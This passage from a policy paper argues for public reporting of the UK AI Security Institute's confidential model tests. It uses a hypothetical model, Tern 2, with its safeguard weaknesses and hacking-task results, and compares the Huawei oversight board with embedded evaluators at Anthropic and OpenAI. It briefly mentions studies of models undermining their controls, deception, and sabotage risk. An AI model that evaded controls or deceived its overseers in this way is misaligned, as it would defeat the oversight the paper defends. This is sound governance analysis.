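If the ISC examined the test of Tern 2, its members could read the prompts, the tasks and Larkfield's account of its repairs. The public might get the model's name, the main result and the committee's opinion on whether AISI had handled the weaknesses well. MPs outside the committee would learn no more than the public, because members who disclosed the rest could be prosecuted.

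AISI does not appear to be within the ISC's remit, although the National Cyber Security Centre is, as part of GCHQ. The committee has complained for years that governments give security work to other departments without extending its remit to cover it. It has also objected that its own staff belong to the Cabinet Office, some of whose work it oversees. That problem would be worse if it also oversaw AISI, which is now in the Cabinet Office. Most members are politicians rather than scientists, so they would need technical staff to tell them whether a test was any good.

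### Create a board to report on secret tests

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Banbury to look for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearance. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the arrangement in 2013 because it left the company policing itself. The government responded by creating the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board, which published a report every year from 2015 to 2021.

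The head of the NCSC chaired the board in its later years, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments and from phone companies that used Huawei's equipment. The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code in confidence and told the company and its British customers about flaws. The board reviewed the staff's work, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year.

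These reports were blunt, considering that a Huawei executive sat on the board. In 2019 the board wrote that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It had seen no material progress on problems it had raised the year before. For example, one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption software, which made it very hard to keep them all up to date. The board blamed poor engineering, and reported that the NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. A year later it disclosed that the centre had found a flaw serious enough for British operators to take extraordinary action, but didn't explain how the flaw could be exploited.

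The Huawei board is the closest precedent for AISI, because it dealt with secret, government-supervised tests of a named company's product. A similar board for Tern 2 could publish everything except the exact weaknesses, the live tasks and the details of Larkfield's new filter. It would be particularly useful on repairs, about which AISI publishes little, whereas the Huawei board reported year after year on whether the company had kept its promises.

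The board could not make anyone act on its findings. Ministers read its warnings and still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply part of Britain's 5G network. They reversed that decision in July, after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips and tools it relied on. The centre also struggled for years to confirm that the source code it had examined was the code running in British networks. AISI has a similar problem, because it often tests a version of a model that the developer later changes.

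Huawei also had a strong reason to put up with bad publicity, since British operators might have stopped buying its equipment if it had closed the centre. But Larkfield can sell Tern 2 in Britain without AISI's approval. Unless the government made testing a condition of its own contracts, or Parliament made it compulsory, Larkfield could withdraw after the first critical report.

### Put outside evaluators inside the company

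In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. One person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

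Anthropic was the first company to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so the evaluators would see that material and share their evidence and conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto publication, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it could require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

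A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its six-week study of how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. METR had meanwhile published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

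| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about that |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | Any information that is not already public | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Trade secrets and other non-public information, on request; all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
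| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, but not because a finding is unfavourable; what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

The November assessment is the best test of these terms so far. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

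Readers therefore know what METR concluded, how unsure it was and roughly where the gaps are. They can't check whether the hidden evidence supports a figure of 2 better than one of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

Even so, the public learned things that Anthropic had not told it. In a public report that August, the company had described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)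 accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said that they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The wording of a redaction clause is a poor guide to how much a company will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic had narrower rights for the November assessment but removed far more, probably because METR had seen far more. The October review relied on a single internal report, while the November assessment also drew on training data and staff interviews.

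When Byrne complained to the Prime Minister on 30 November about redacted evidence, he was probably referring to the November assessment. In the transcript, Byrne says the evidence was about Anthropic's use of AI to keep AI safe, but METR assessed how much AI speeds up the company's research. Burnham did not address the redactions in his reply. An FOI request would not help MPs see the redacted material, because neither Anthropic nor METR is a public body.

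A company can also limit a study before there is anything to redact. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that the team might not be able to reach a definite answer. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of its chief executive's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a particular weakness because companies use those models to build the next ones. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the committee has no duty to inform a government.

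Money could also influence evaluators. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

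If Larkfield admitted evaluators on terms like these, they could see all six parts of the finding on Tern 2 and more about its training than AISI would. The public would learn what the evaluators concluded, but Larkfield would decide how much of the evidence to show the public. A government could copy the most useful term, the evaluator's right to disclose that the company has removed something important, without giving the company control over the rest.

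### A minimum duty for AISI

The government could combine the better parts of these arrangements in a short law. None of the ten gaps identified in *Guardrails for growth* concerns AISI's own reporting, so a bill that closed them all would still need something like this:

1. Within one month of a model's launch, AISI must publish the model's name, its developer, the version tested and the dates of the test. It must also name any launched model that it asked to test before release and did not receive. Release to selected customers counts as a launch. Once a year, AISI must publish the number of models it has tested that have not been launched.
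2. Within three months of the launch, AISI must publish a summary of the main results and the method. The summary must state how many weaknesses AISI found, how serious they were and how many still worked when it last checked. AISI may postpone a summary once, for up to three months, if it announces the delay.
3. Where AISI leaves out something that readers would need to judge a result, it must mark the gap and give the reason. It must also disclose who asked for the omission, whether a conclusion depends on it and when AISI will consider it again. Embarrassment is not a reason.
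4. An independent reviewer, appointed by Parliament, must have access to everything AISI leaves out. The reviewer must report to Parliament every year on whether the reasons were good enough, and identify any that were not.

If Larkfield launched Tern 2 on 10 April, AISI would have to publish something like this by 10 July:

| Item | Entry for Tern 2 |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Tern 2, by Larkfield. Tested in March, launched on 10 April. |
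| Main result | Completed 26 of 40 hacking tasks. The best earlier model completed 15. |
| Method | Simulated company network, ten attempts at each task. Four specialists spent 60 hours attacking the safeguards. |
| Weaknesses | Two serious ways past the safeguards. One still worked on 1 July. |
| Left out: the prompts | They could help an attacker. AISI will consider them again in January. |
| Left out: the 40 tasks | AISI is still using them. It will consider them again in January. |
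| Left out: how the new filter works | Trade secret, omitted at Larkfield's request. No conclusion depends on it. AISI will consider it again in January. |

The law would have to override any confidentiality terms that conflicted with it. It should cover only models that AISI receives after the law takes effect, so that every company knows the rules before it lends a model.

The strongest objection to the list is that AISI could lose access to companies' models. AISI has named many models from OpenAI and Anthropic and has continued to receive new ones, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may mind being named more. If one of them lends models only on condition of anonymity, it might stop lending them, and the government would lose its early view of that company's most dangerous models. Naming companies that refuse access would discourage this, but might not deter one acting at the White House's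 request. Parliament would have to accept some risk of losing access, or make access compulsory as the EU has done.

The deadline might pass while a weakness can still be exploited. Disclosing that one way past Tern 2's safeguards remained open could prompt attackers to look for it. The extra danger is usually small, because AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and attackers already assume that they exist. The danger would be larger if Tern 2 were the only model that could help someone make a pathogen. In that case, AISI could postpone the summary, but after six months it would have to publish it, with a marked gap in place of the most dangerous result.

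It can be hard to explain a redaction clearly without revealing what it hides, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions. AISI would have the same difficulty if it were required to give reasons, and its officials might resort to a vague phrase such as "commercial and security sensitivities". The law could let AISI publish a general reason and give the exact one to the reviewer, but readers would then depend on the reviewer to notice when the general reason was only an excuse.

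That kind of review has some precedent. In March 2026 METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the redactions against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. Britain also has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who can see secret material and publishes reports on how the law is working, although ministers appoint the reviewer.

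But the public would still have to trust a reviewer who has seen evidence it can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to rely on auditors, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk and so no agreed standard for an auditor to apply. She thinks other researchers need the evidence itself to develop such standards. Reviewing AISI's redactions would be easier than auditing a company's safety, since it is simpler to judge whether a paragraph would help an attacker than whether a model is safe. Judging whether a missing paragraph matters to the conclusion is harder, and two competent reviewers could disagree about it.
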